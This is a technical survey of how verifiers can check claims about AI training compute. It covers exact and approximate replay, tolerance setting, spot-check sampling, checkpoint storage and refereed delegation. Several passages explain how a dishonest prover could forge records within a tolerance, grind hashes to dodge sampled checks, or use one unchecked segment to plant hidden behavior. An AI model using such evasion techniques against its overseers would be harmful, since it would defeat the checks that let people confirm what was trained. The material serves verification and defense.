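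Researchers measured the precision of tensor cores by adding 1, −1 and a small power of two. On Ampere, the result included 2^−24 but not 2^−25, so the chip keeps 24 binary digits. When they added one and a half times 2^−24, the chip dropped the extra half. This and similar tests showed that tensor cores cut off surplus digits rather than rounding to the nearest value.

The resulting simulator covers the Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace generations. It passed all 100,000 tests, but these compared it with Badash and colleagues' own GPU programs, which sent instructions directly to the tensor cores. In real training, a library such as cuBLAS also divides large matrices and combines the pieces, using rules that NVIDIA does not fully publish.

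*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* supplies much of this missing information. It shows by experiment how cuBLAS divides and combines its sums, and presents replacement programs in Triton based on the results. These matched cuBLAS's output every time on H100, GB200 and GB300 GPUs, except in one case that the paper attributes to a cuBLAS bug. The replacements are fast because they run on the tensor cores, but for the same reason they don't let a verifier replay one GPU generation's arithmetic on another. A verifier could in principle combine the paper's rules for the large sums with Hawkeye's rules for the small ones.

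The simulator is slow, which limits what the verifier can do with it. On an Apple M4 Pro processor, multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns took between 41 and 53 seconds, depending on the number format and GPU being imitated. Each of the reference run's GPUs would do the same multiplication in about a third of a millisecond. One step of the reference run contains as much arithmetic as 730 million such multiplications, so replaying it would take about 1,100 years on one M4 Pro, or nine or ten hours on a million of them.

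Badash and colleagues consider a slow simulator acceptable because an auditor needs to run it only once. That is reasonable for a single disputed multiplication, but not for a segment of a thousand steps. They suggest that a GPU version would be faster, but have not built one.

Hawkeye also does not cover attention, convolution, complete models or training across several machines. A simulator can reproduce an order of additions that is built into a chip. When chips combine results by exchanging messages, however, the order can depend on which message arrives first, and a simulator cannot recover that order unless the prover recorded it. The same problem arises within a GPU when a program adds each contribution as it finishes. For an exact replay, the prover would therefore have to fix or record the order of these additions, even if it left its matrix multiplications unchanged.

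### Reports from AI companies

AI companies have their own reasons to make training repeatable. Google described exactly repeatable training for its PaLM model in 2022, and in 2023 it reported using deterministic replay to find faulty hardware while training Gemini. Chinese companies have since published the most detailed accounts.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes GPU programs written to give the same bits on every run, and the same result for a token wherever it appears in a batch. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the simple formula gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a tenth of the reference run and just below the EU's threshold.

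This required changes throughout the system. DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix multiplication library. In the backward pass of attention, each processor on the GPU now writes to its own area of memory, and the software adds the results in a fixed order. DeepSeek made a similar change to the parts that send tokens between the model's experts, where the order in which tokens arrived had affected the result.

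DeepSeek calls the overhead "minimal" but gives no figure for training as a whole. It reports that its matrix multiplication matches or beats the usual method in most major cases. If the total overhead is small, a prover could make its own runs repeatable with far less overhead than RepOps adds, though a verifier would still need matching hardware and software.

DeepSeek randomly rounds some gradients up or down before sending them between GPUs, which halves the data sent but would complicate a replay. Donaghy and colleagues warn that random rounding prevents exact replay unless each random number depends only on the seed and a fixed position. A verifier would therefore need to know how DeepSeek's software generates these numbers.

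ByteDance engineers find bugs by repeating training runs exactly. Zhou and colleagues' OpGuard takes short fingerprints of the intermediate results in two runs and finds the first operation where they differ. Engineers have used it to diagnose more than twenty problems in pre-training and later training, reducing the time needed from days to minutes. A verifier could use the same comparison to find where a replay departs from the prover's record, but harmless differences between the runs must be removed first, or the earliest mismatch will not indicate an error.

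Exact repetition is also becoming a standard option in training software. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to its Primus training software, describes a deterministic mode and distinguishes it from reusing a seed.

### Replaying reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model therefore produces its own training data. If a replay generates one different token, the rest of that answer may also differ, and the next update will use different text.

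Companies usually use separate programs to write the answers and to train on them. With the same weights, both programs should calculate the same probability for each token, but they divide the work differently, so they add numbers in different orders and get different results. Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, measured this disagreement in a model with 30 billion parameters. For comparable tokens, the typical disagreement was 65% to 96% as large as the change from a full training step.

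Such disagreements can ruin training. The model's score on a set of competition math problems peaked at about step 220, then fell to 2.2% by step 300. With software that made the two programs agree exactly, the model kept improving for all 300 steps. Developers therefore have a reason to want exactly matching results in reinforcement learning even if no verifier requires them.

Until recently, fixing the order of addition made computation much slower. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents a method that makes the training and inference programs add in the same tree-shaped order, however many GPUs share each matrix. When Zhu and colleagues tested this method, its forward pass reached at most 36% of normal speed. Another system with a fixed order cut training throughput by up to 91%.

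Estimates of the overhead for text generation alone also vary. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports about 34% for SGLang, a program for running language models, and notes that SGLang's developers extended the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. In a test with 11 simultaneous requests, *LLM-42* (2026) found that making one request deterministic reduced total throughput by 56%, because the whole batch had to use the slower programs.

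Zhu and colleagues' own system, UniMatch, avoids most of this slowdown by removing the additions whose order matters. Where possible, each GPU computes complete entries of a matrix product, so the system only has to collect them. Where GPUs must add partial results, UniMatch first converts them to whole numbers on a common scale. Both programs can then divide the work in any way. On two models of about 30 billion parameters, a training step took between 0.98 and 1.04 times as long as usual.

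This result makes exact replay look much more practical than OPEN-1B does, but UniMatch solves a narrower problem. It makes two programs compute the same token probabilities, which come from the forward pass. A replay must also reproduce the gradients, the weight updates and the random choice of each token. UniMatch has not been shown to give the same bits on different manufacturers' chips.

vLLM's *Reproducibility*, part of the documentation for a reinforcement learning tool called vime, covers more of the process. It lists the settings needed to repeat a whole experiment exactly. The user has to remove one fast attention program, turn on deterministic modes for both generation and training, and fix the pattern of communication between GPUs. The example is a model with 0.5 billion parameters that learns to solve school mathematics problems, and the guide gives no overhead.

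Larger systems often save time by generating answers while training continues. Some answers then come from weights that are several updates old, and how long each answer takes to generate affects which weights produce it. Even if the arithmetic is reproducible, a verifier can't replay such a run exactly without a record of which weights produced each part of every answer and the order in which the answers reached the training program. Zhu and colleagues' 300-step comparison avoided this problem by training only on answers from the current weights.

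The prover could instead save the generated answers and their scores, and the verifier could treat them as ordinary training data. The verifier could then replay the weight updates exactly, but would not check the generation. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so generation accounts for a quarter of the compute if the prover trains on every token once. The share is larger if the prover discards some of the answers.

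## Can a verifier accept a replay that only comes close?

A verifier can accept a replay that ends near the prover's checkpoint instead of matching it bit for bit. It must first set a tolerance, the largest difference it will treat as honest. The prover can then train at full speed with its usual software, and the verifier can use a different type of GPU. But any record within the tolerance passes, even if it did not come from honest training.

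### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed the first check of this kind in *Proof-of-Learning*. They intended it for a company that wants to prove it trained a model somebody else claims to own, and for a developer who pays strangers to do part of the training.

During training, the prover saves the weights every k steps. It also logs which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight adjustment. The verifier then does the following:

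1. It tests whether the starting weights look like fresh random numbers. If the prover started from an existing model, it must supply a log for that model too.
2. It measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighboring checkpoints.
3. It chooses the segments with the largest movements in each epoch and replays them from the prover's checkpoints.
4. It measures the distance between its own weights and the prover's next checkpoint, and rejects the log if the distance exceeds the tolerance.

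To compute the Euclidean distance, a common measure, the verifier subtracts one list of weights from the other, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. Jia and colleagues chose the largest updates because honest updates tend to be small, so they expected a forger's shortcuts to produce unusually large ones.

To find a suitable tolerance, they trained two image-recognition networks for 78,000 steps each and compared the replay errors with the distance between two independently trained models. For the smaller network, replaying a single step gave an error of about 0.1% of that distance. Replaying the whole run with the same starting weights and data order gave an error of 95.5%, so the result was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. PyTorch's deterministic settings reduced this error to 57% for the smaller network but did not help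 with the larger one. For the smaller network, replaying one epoch (390 steps) at a time gave a lower error than the deterministic settings did, without slowing the training.

Jia and colleagues therefore recommended a tolerance above the largest error in an honest replay and below the distance between independently trained models. They also argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that researchers have since forged logs that pass the check, using less computation than honest training takes.

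### Setting the tolerance

A useful tolerance depends on how far the weights move in the segment. Suppose that between checkpoints 400 and 401 of the reference run, a typical weight changes by 0.0001. With 10^12 weights, the distance between the two checkpoints is

√(10^12 × 0.0001²) = 100

Suppose also that after an honest replay on another type of GPU, a typical weight differs from the prover's by 0.000001. The replay then ends at a distance of 1 from checkpoint 401. These figures are invented, but they show what happens as the tolerance grows:

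| Tolerance | Share of the segment's movement | Honest record (distance 1) | False record at distance 10 | Record in which the weights never moved (distance 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 3 | 3% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 20 | 20% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 150 | 150% | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Jia and colleagues' rule doesn't exclude the last row. If two independently trained models would be 5,000 apart, the rule allows any tolerance between 1 and 5,000. Jia and colleagues also suggest setting the tolerance to the average length of a few weight updates, but whether this works depends on the path training takes. If all thousand steps went in the same direction, each would have a length of 0.1, and a tolerance of 0.1 would reject the honest record. If the steps went in unrelated directions, they would partly cancel, so each would need a length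 of about 3.2 to cover the same distance, and a tolerance of 3.2 would work well.

Honest replays also vary. Suppose their distances follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With a tolerance of 1.4, the verifier would reject only 2.3% of honest segments, but an honest prover checked on 30 segments would have about a 50% chance of failing at least once. With a tolerance of 2, the verifier would reject fewer than one honest segment in three million. Real errors may not follow a bell curve, though, and a hardware fault during training could put an honest record far outside either tolerance.

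Longer segments need a larger tolerance because the differences have more steps to grow over. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which applies the replay test to rules on large training runs, makes the tolerance depend on the hardware noise and the number of steps. Some hardware and software also produce much more noise than others. In *SciCheck*, the tolerance for one type of small image network ranged from 5% to 84% of a segment's movement, and one segment passed although the prover had computed only 35 of its 50 steps.

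Replaying the same segment again does little to fix a loose tolerance, because a false record that falls within the tolerance once will usually do so again. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) found this in checks of multi-stage AI workflows, a different task from training. With five re-executions per check, the original threshold caught 2 of 29 false results that were close to the true ones. A threshold set separately for each execution caught 19 of them using the same re-executions. Neither threshold rejected an honest result.

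### What later designs changed

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the replay error relative to the segment's own movement:

error = distance between replay and record ÷ average of the two movements

The two movements are how far the weights moved in the replay and in the prover's record. In the example, an honest record has an error of about 1%. If the weights in the record never moved, the error is 200%, the highest possible, because the replay moved 100 and the record moved 0, which is a difference of 100 divided by an average of 50. Dividing by the average movement prevents a verifier from choosing a tolerance that looks small next to the whole run but is large for one segment.

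Choi and colleagues also limit the prover's choices before training starts. The prover hashes its dataset together with a random number, and the hash seeds the starting weights and the data order. The prover therefore can't easily choose either one to suit a record it wants to produce.

They also add a test that takes little compute and needs no replay. A language model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and the effect fades over later training segments. The verifier can therefore check whether each checkpoint shows this improvement on the text the prover says it used.

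The test also gives an upper estimate of how much of the claimed text the prover skipped. Suppose the verifier measures the improvement on text that the prover kept out of training and sets a threshold that 10% of those scores fall below. If the prover had skipped all the claimed text, about 10% of it would also score below the threshold. If only 2% does, the prover probably skipped no more than about a fifth of the claimed text.

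Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained for 18,000 steps. The estimate used 1% of the text and consistently distinguished complete training from training that skipped even a small part of the data. They put the added compute at 1.3% of the compute used for the original training, which would cost about $1.8 million for the reference run.

A developer that skips text may use less compute than the minimum it claims, and one that trains on undisclosed extra text may use more than the maximum it claims. The test that needs little compute can't find text that the verifier doesn't know about, but a replay can. When Choi and colleagues added 5% of text from a different source to one segment, the replay ended further from the record than repeated honest runs did. But a verifier that replays only some segments could miss a modest amount of text added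 to a few of those it doesn't replay. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, where nobody can fix the data order in advance.

Other designs remove most of the tolerance. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) blame it for the weakness of the original scheme. Their scheme assigns the prover its random seeds, replays randomly chosen stages and allows only a very small difference for rounding between machines. They also lower the goal from catching every cheat to making cheating unprofitable. For example, if a contractor could save $14 million by cutting the reference run short and had a 20% chance of being caught, a penalty above $70 million would make cheating unprofitable on average. The same penalty might not deter a government that wants a secret model for military reasons.

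In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) use exact hashes. After every step, their software multiplies the weights by a fixed, narrower matrix and hashes the result, which is faster than hashing all the weights. A companion program on the prover's own machines then repeats randomly chosen steps and compares the hashes. Since the replay uses the same hardware and compiled program, it doesn't have to allow for differences between GPUs. With this scheme, training a language model with 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. However, the practical version relies on the prover being unable to alter or imitate the companion program, which a state that controls the whole data center may be able to do.

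### A tolerance for each operation

A verifier can also apply tolerances to individual operations, before small differences grow. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) does this with two kinds of limit for operators, the basic functions that make up a model's calculation, such as matrix multiplication.

The first comes from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, a single operation has a relative rounding error of at most u = 2^−24, or about 0.00000006. For a sum of n numbers added one after another, the error is at most

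(n − 1)u ÷ (1 − (n − 1)u) × the sum of the numbers' absolute values

For 4,096 numbers whose absolute values add up to 1,000, this worst-case limit is about 0.24. It is very loose because it assumes every rounding error is as large as possible and pushes the result in the same direction. If the errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel out, and the limit grows only with the square root of the number of additions. In this example it falls to about 0.015, with at least 99.93% confidence.

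The second kind of limit comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs using four types of NVIDIA GPU and compared every operator's results between every pair of GPUs. To set the limits, they recorded the spread of the differences, took the largest values across all pairs and inputs, and multiplied them by three as a safety margin. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

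Combining the limits for thousands of operators would make the whole model's tolerance too large to be useful. Instead, a challenger who disputes the prover's final result looks for the operator where the disagreement began. The prover divides the calculation into parts, and the challenger identifies the first part whose output differs by too much. They divide that part in the same way and continue until one operator remains, which takes 11 to 13 rounds if they halve the calculation each time. Both sides agree on that operator's inputs, so earlier differences no longer matter. If the prover's output exceeds the theoretical limit, the prover loses. Otherwise, a committee can repeat the operation and vote using the tighter, measured limits.

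Yao and colleagues then searched for small changes that would change a model's answer while staying within the limits. They grouped the attempts by difficulty, and the table shows the highest success rate of any group.

| Limit | BERT-large (language) | ResNet-152 (images) | Qwen3-8B (language) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical, worst case | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |
| Theoretical, errors partly cancel | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
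| Measured on GPUs | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even after Yao and colleagues made the measured limits three times looser, the limits stopped every attempted attack. The limits also produced no false alarms in tests on 1,000 honest inputs, although the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%. Running Qwen3-8B with the required settings took only 0.3% longer. For a fourth model, the image generator Stable Diffusion, Yao and colleagues measured the cost of a dispute but did not test attacks. New GPUs or software would require new measurements. Without them, the system might wrongly flag honest provers.

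All these tests ran models that had already been trained. Yao and colleagues outline, but have not tested, an extension to training in which the two sides would first find the earliest disputed step and then the disputed operator within it. Their tests also used 32-bit arithmetic rather than the lower-precision formats common in large training runs. The tighter theoretical limit assumes that errors average zero, which may not hold on tensor cores because they cut off surplus digits.

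Lower precision also requires more tolerance. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) examines a quick check of matrix multiplication. The verifier multiplies both the original matrices and the claimed product by a random vector, then compares the results. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion to repeat the full multiplication. On an NVIDIA H200 GPU, an error of up to 0.1% of the output could go undetected in a 16-bit format, and up to 0.5% in an 8-bit one.

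### Checking generated text

A similar problem arises when companies run models for customers, who may want to check whether the company used the promised model or a cheaper one. *DiFR* (2025) points out that exact comparison is often impractical here because many services use several types of GPU and different software.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses a tolerance instead. Just before a language model outputs each token, it computes a list of numbers called the last hidden state. Once every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest of these numbers, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. A compact encoding reduces each record to 258 bytes. The verifier runs the model on the same text and checks whether its numbers are close enough to the recorded ones.

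In tests on three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, the check accepted every honest result across two types of GPU and three attention programs. It rejected every result from a different model, an altered prompt or a lower precision than promised. These perfect scores somewhat overstate the check's reliability, because Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after seeing the errors in some of the same tests. They also found only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit results, so a provider that secretly switched to 8 bits might be hard to catch.

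Text generation is easier to check than training because the verifier already has the finished text. The provider has to generate one token at a time, and the GPU spends most of that time moving data from memory. The verifier can process all the tokens at once, which Ong and colleagues say is up to 100 times faster. This takes roughly the same number of FLOP but keeps the GPU much busier. Replaying training gets no such speedup because training already processes many tokens at once. Each generated answer also starts from the same fixed weights, so differences do not carry over from one answer to the next as they do between training steps.

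A verifier could apply this kind of check to the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning, which are difficult to reproduce exactly. The check would help confirm which model processed the answers, but not how much compute was used to write them. Ong and colleagues note that TOPLOC can't detect speculative decoding, which uses a smaller model to draft text for a larger one.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate cheating

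A tight tolerance would probably catch a mistake that affects much of the training, such as a contractor's software using the wrong data order or learning rate, because the weights would end much further from the replay's than rounding could explain. A smaller mistake, such as one corrupted value, might pass, but that matters little for a compute claim because the chips still did the same number of operations.

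A cheating prover can look for a false record that falls within the tolerance. It may know the tolerance or be able to estimate it from its own replays, and it can try many records before submitting one. Catching accidental errors or a few known attacks is therefore weak evidence of the least work needed to make a false record that passes. The quick matrix check has the same weakness, because a prover that knows the random vector in advance can hide an error of any size.

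The security claim for Proof-of-Learning failed soon after publication, while the assumption behind SHA-256 puzzles has held for years. Zhao and colleagues cite research suggesting that a provably secure version of Proof-of-Learning would require solving hard open problems in deep learning theory.

A tolerance also doesn't translate into a number of FLOP. In the example, a record within 3% of the segment's movement does not show that the prover did 97% of the computation. The distance only measures where the weights ended up, and nobody has established how much computation it takes to get that close.

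A customer who mainly worries about bugs or a careless contractor can reasonably rely on a close replay, provided the tolerance is small compared with how far the weights move during the segment. A treaty inspector who suspects a well-resourced state has good reason to insist on exact replay where possible. Where exact replay isn't possible, the inspector would at least need commitments made during training, seeds the prover couldn't choose freely, and segments picked at random after the prover had committed to them.

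## How much of a run has to be re-executed?

A verifier that replays about 300 randomly chosen segments has a 95% chance of catching a prover that faked 1% of the run's segments. The number of segments to replay hardly depends on how many the run contains, so shorter segments reduce the total amount of replay. But they also require the prover to keep more checkpoints, and for a model with 10^12 parameters, storage soon becomes a bigger problem than computation.

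### Commit, draw, replay

A spot check has three steps:

1. Before training, the prover sends the verifier a hash of the code, data order and seeds. During training, it sends a hash of every checkpoint as it saves it.
2. After the last hash arrives, the verifier chooses segments using a random number that did not exist until then.
3. The prover hands over the checkpoints for those segments. The verifier confirms that they match the hashes, replays the segments and compares the results with the record.

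A prover that knew in advance which segments would be re-executed could train honestly in those and invent the rest. *SciCheck* suggests choosing the segments with a random number taken from the next block of a blockchain. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for checking outsourced fine-tuning, combines a number of this kind with the prover's own commitments.

The commitments alone would not be a safe source of randomness for choosing which segments to re-execute, because a prover could keep changing them until the choice missed every segment it had faked. For each attempt, it could change one bit of a false checkpoint and recompute the hash. If it had faked 1% of the segments and each choice had a 5% chance of missing them all, it would succeed after about 20 attempts on average.

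The segments also have to form one continuous run. In OVIG, each committed state is both the end of one segment and the start of the next. The first state must match the agreed starting model, and the last must match the model the prover delivers. SciCheck's protocol does not yet require this, so a prover could commit to segments from one run and deliver a model from another.

### The chance of catching a false segment

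Suppose a share s of the segments is false. A single random check lands on a genuine segment with probability 1 − s, and k checks all land on genuine segments with probability (1 − s)^k. The chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore

1 − (1 − s)^k

With s = 1% and k = 300, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A verifier that never checks the same segment twice does slightly better. A 95% chance of detection requires roughly 3/s checks.

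| False share of the reference run | Compute it represents | Checks for a 95% chance | Share replayed, with 100-step segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10^25 FLOP | 29 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 10^24 FLOP | 299 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 10^23 FLOP | 2,995 | 30% |

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply the same formula to treaty inspections of the data entering and leaving a data center. They calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting 0.1% misreporting, however much data passes through.

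A run with 1% false segments would fail at least one of 300 checks 95% of the time. This does not mean that a run that passes all 300 has a 95% chance of being honest. A single false segment among 10,000 would go undetected 97% of the time. Missing it hardly matters for a compute claim, since 100 steps of the reference run take only 10^22 FLOP, but one segment might be enough to plant a hidden behavior in the model.

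The formula also assumes that honest segments always pass. At the error rate Lei and colleagues measured at ByteDance, the reference run would contain about 36 silent hardware errors. If each error spoiled one of 10,000 segments, 300 exact replays would include at least one spoiled segment about two-thirds of the time, and the verifier would then reject an honest prover. Later segments would still pass, because their replays start from the checkpoint the prover saved, which already contains the effects of any earlier errors.

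The verifier could allow a few failures, but it would then need more checks. With 1,000 checks and a rule that rejects any run with eight or more failures, it would catch about 96% of runs in which 1% of segments are false and wrongly reject about 3% of honest ones. The verifier would have to replay 10% of the run instead of 3%.

### SciCheck's experiments

SciCheck, published in November 2026, tested spot checks on three types of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. One classified particle-physics data, one distinguished cats from dogs, and one learned to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits. Some of the simulated cheats reversed the signs of gradients or trained on corrupted data. Others stopped training early and resubmitted their last genuine checkpoint for every remaining segment.

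The verifier replayed ten segments of 50 steps from each run. Reversed gradients and corrupted data affected every segment, so all of those runs failed. For the runs that stopped early, the results were close to the formula:

| Share of training skipped | Predicted to pass | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% comes from the cat-and-dog network, where 22 of 45 runs passed. In 21 of those 22, none of the ten checks covered a false segment, so most of the excess came from unlucky draws.

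SciCheck also has a statistical test, which compares a summary of the prover's gradients with the same summary from a model the verifier trains itself. The test could not detect skipped training, because cheating provers replaced the missing statistics with slightly altered copies of their genuine ones. Given one fabricated and one honest run, it ranked the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

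The verifier's own training run is also why SciCheck as a whole takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model. The spot check took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, and between 1.5% and 13% of the retraining time for networks with 300,000 parameters. A verifier checking only compute could probably leave out the statistical test.

These experiments confirm the sampling arithmetic but provide little evidence about whether sampling would catch a determined forger, because the simulated cheats did not include false checkpoints built to pass a replay.

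### The storage problem

In the reference run, each checkpoint takes up 12 terabytes. The table shows what 300 checks would require with segments of different lengths.

| Steps per segment | Time between checkpoints | Share of the run replayed | Storage for all checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83 minutes | 30% | 12 petabytes |
| 100 | 8 minutes | 3% | 120 petabytes |
| 10 | 50 seconds | 0.3% | 1.2 exabytes (1,200 petabytes) |

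Multiplying the last two columns always gives 3.6 petabytes, the size of 300 checkpoints, so for a fixed number of checks, reducing the replay tenfold increases the storage tenfold.

With 100-step segments, the replay would take about 2.1 million GPU-hours and cost $4.2 million. A verifier with 1,000 GPUs like the prover's would need 87 days, or about nine days with ten-step segments. In both cases, it would also have to receive at least 3.6 petabytes of starting checkpoints, which would take more than three days over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection.

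The prover might have to keep its checkpoints for a long time. Cankaya and colleagues point out that a prover has to store all the data it hashed for as long as the agreement requires, or for as long as it wants to be able to show that it complied.

### Ways to store less

One option is to save checkpoints less often. On the language model Qwen3, Su and colleagues reduced storage and data transfer by a factor of 1,996 by keeping evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step. Their protocol still caught every attack they tried, and the whole system added 14.3% to the computation. But the reference run would then have only 500 segments, and a verifier would have to replay about 45% of the run to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of five false segments.

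A prover whose own machines give exactly repeatable results can hash its state every ten steps but save it only every thousand. When the verifier chooses a ten-step segment, the prover starts from the last checkpoint saved before it and recomputes the state it needs. Storage stays at 12 petabytes and the verifier replays only 0.3% of the run, but the prover has to recompute an average of 495 steps for each check, or about 15% of the run for 300 checks.

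SciCheck instead has the prover commit to one epoch at a time. The verifier immediately chooses some of that epoch's segments, and the prover deletes the rest. The entire reference run could be a single epoch, so the prover would need to commit over a shorter period, such as a day. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, one day produces about 173 checkpoints, which take up 2.1 petabytes instead of 120.

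This creates a new weakness if the total number of checks is fixed, because a prover that has seen all 300 choices knows that nobody will check the remaining segments. SciCheck suggests choosing each segment independently with the same probability. At a probability of 3%, the verifier would choose about five segments a day, and a prover with 100 false segments would have only a 5% chance of escaping detection.

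Liu and Sharma avoid storing checkpoints. Their software copies the state before each step, runs the step, and commits to the result before it is revealed whether that step will be checked. If the step is checked, the software repeats it immediately. Otherwise, it discards the copy. In their experiments, it checked 1% of steps. In the reference run, that would be 10,000 checks, which would give a 95% chance of catching a prover that faked 0.03% of the steps, provided the prover could not tamper with the checking program.

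### Shavit's proposal for large runs

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* brought segment replay into the discussion of AI treaties in 2023. Earlier replay schemes checked a record supplied by the prover, which might be unrelated to what its chips had done, so Shavit proposed tying the record to the chips.

Each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would occasionally save a hash of the model weights in its memory, at random times. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and collect the hashes. For each hash, the prover would have to supply a training transcript that led to those weights. The inspectors and the prover would then replay parts of the transcript on a chip cluster they both trusted. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that a prover could not train on chips that the inspectors didn't know about.

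Shavit estimated how many chips inspectors would have to sample. Suppose an agreement limits runs to 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than the reference run uses, and a company owns 100,000 chips as fast as NVIDIA's H100. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, sampling 60 chips a year would give inspectors a 90% chance of catching a run that used at least twice the limit. If the company owned ten million chips, they would have to sample about 6,000 a year.

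The replay itself was less developed. Shavit called the required protocol Proof-of-Training-Transcript and left a secure version as an open problem. A secure version has to withstand a prover that knows the true transcript and is willing to use more compute on a forgery than on the original run. Shavit expected storage and replay costs to grow in proportion to the compute used, and thought companies would accept an overhead of 1% much more easily than 20%.

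In later work on treaties, Scher and Thiergart also include partial re-running in a mutually trusted data center among their verification methods. They note that it could check practically every property of a run, including its data and model design.

### Two providers and a referee

A customer can also pay two providers to run the same job, then compare their answers. If the answers differ, somebody has to find out which is wrong without repeating the whole computation. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published a way to do this, called refereed delegation, in 2013.

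Both providers start from the same state, so if they finish in different states, they must have first diverged at some step. The referee finds that step by comparing hashes of their states and repeatedly halving the disputed stretch, much as Yao and colleagues search for a disputed operation. For a million steps, this takes 20 rounds. The referee then executes only the step where they diverged to see which provider was right.

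TrueBit later adapted this approach to blockchains, as did Arbitrum and Optimism, which process transactions outside the main Ethereum chain. The blockchain acts as the referee, so it has to compute something only if two parties disagree.

Arun and colleagues designed Verde to apply refereed delegation to neural networks. One training step of a large model is too much work for a small referee, so Verde narrows the dispute in two phases. In the first, the providers find the step where they diverged. They exchange many hashes at once, because hashes are tiny and hashing a large model after every step takes time. For the reference run, with 100 checkpoints at each level, this would work as follows:

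1. Each provider saves a checkpoint every 10,000 steps during training. The referee compares the hashes and finds the first stretch where they disagree.
2. The providers re-run those 10,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps.
3. They re-run the first disputed 100 steps, saving a checkpoint after each one.

Each provider repeats about 1% of the run and stores 100 checkpoints at a time, which take up 1.2 petabytes. With 20 checkpoints per level, a provider would store a fifth as much but repeat about 5% of the run.

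The second phase finds the first operation within the step, such as a matrix multiplication, where the two records differ. Each provider has hashed every operation's inputs and outputs. How the referee decides depends on what differs:

- If the providers recorded different operations or connected them differently, the referee compares both with the model the customer specified.
- If the inputs differ, the referee asks for proof that they came from the agreed starting checkpoint or from an earlier operation on which both sides agree.
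- If only the outputs differ, the referee computes that operation.

Computing one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Arun and colleagues also describe dividing a large multiplication into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory. The method requires arithmetic results to match exactly, and Verde uses the RepOps library to ensure that they do.

An honest provider always wins a dispute, even against several dishonest ones, but no dispute arises if all the providers submit the same false answer. The second provider has to repeat all the work, which adds at least $139 million to the cost of the reference run, compared with $4.2 million for a 3% spot check. A treaty inspector would also need a second site with 50,000 GPUs for 58 days.

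Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* reports that the company already uses Verde in Judge, a product that lets outsiders check the verdicts of AI models, which is a much smaller task than checking a large training run. For training, Gensyn describes a version that takes less compute and uses a single trainer. A blockchain randomly picks one interval between checkpoints, and a verifier re-executes only that interval. Gensyn relies on penalties much larger than the reward to keep the trainer honest.

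### Making cheating unprofitable

One check is poor evidence that a particular run was honest, but it can make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a customer pays $278 million for the reference run, twice its cost. A contractor that fakes 10% of the segments saves $13.9 million, but one random check gives it a 10% chance of losing the whole payment, an expected loss of $27.8 million. Faking 1% reduces both figures tenfold, so honest training is still more profitable.

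Zhao and colleagues found the same in experiments with small image networks. They divided training into 1,000 stages, set the reward at twice the cost and charged no penalty beyond the lost reward. Honest training earned the most even when each verifier checked only one stage. With ten checks per verifier, a prover lost money unless it trained at least 90% of the stages honestly.

Competition makes cheating more attractive, because a prover that skips work may finish before its rivals. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the number of checks needed with competition grows only logarithmically with the number of stages. If a cheater also pays a penalty comparable to the reward, a constant number of checks is enough.

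### The verifier's dilemma

This reasoning assumes that somebody does the checks. If the system deters cheating, nearly every run is honest, so a verifier can save computation by reporting "success" without replaying anything, and it will almost always be right. But if all verifiers do this, provers can cheat without being caught. Economists and blockchain researchers call this the verifier's dilemma.

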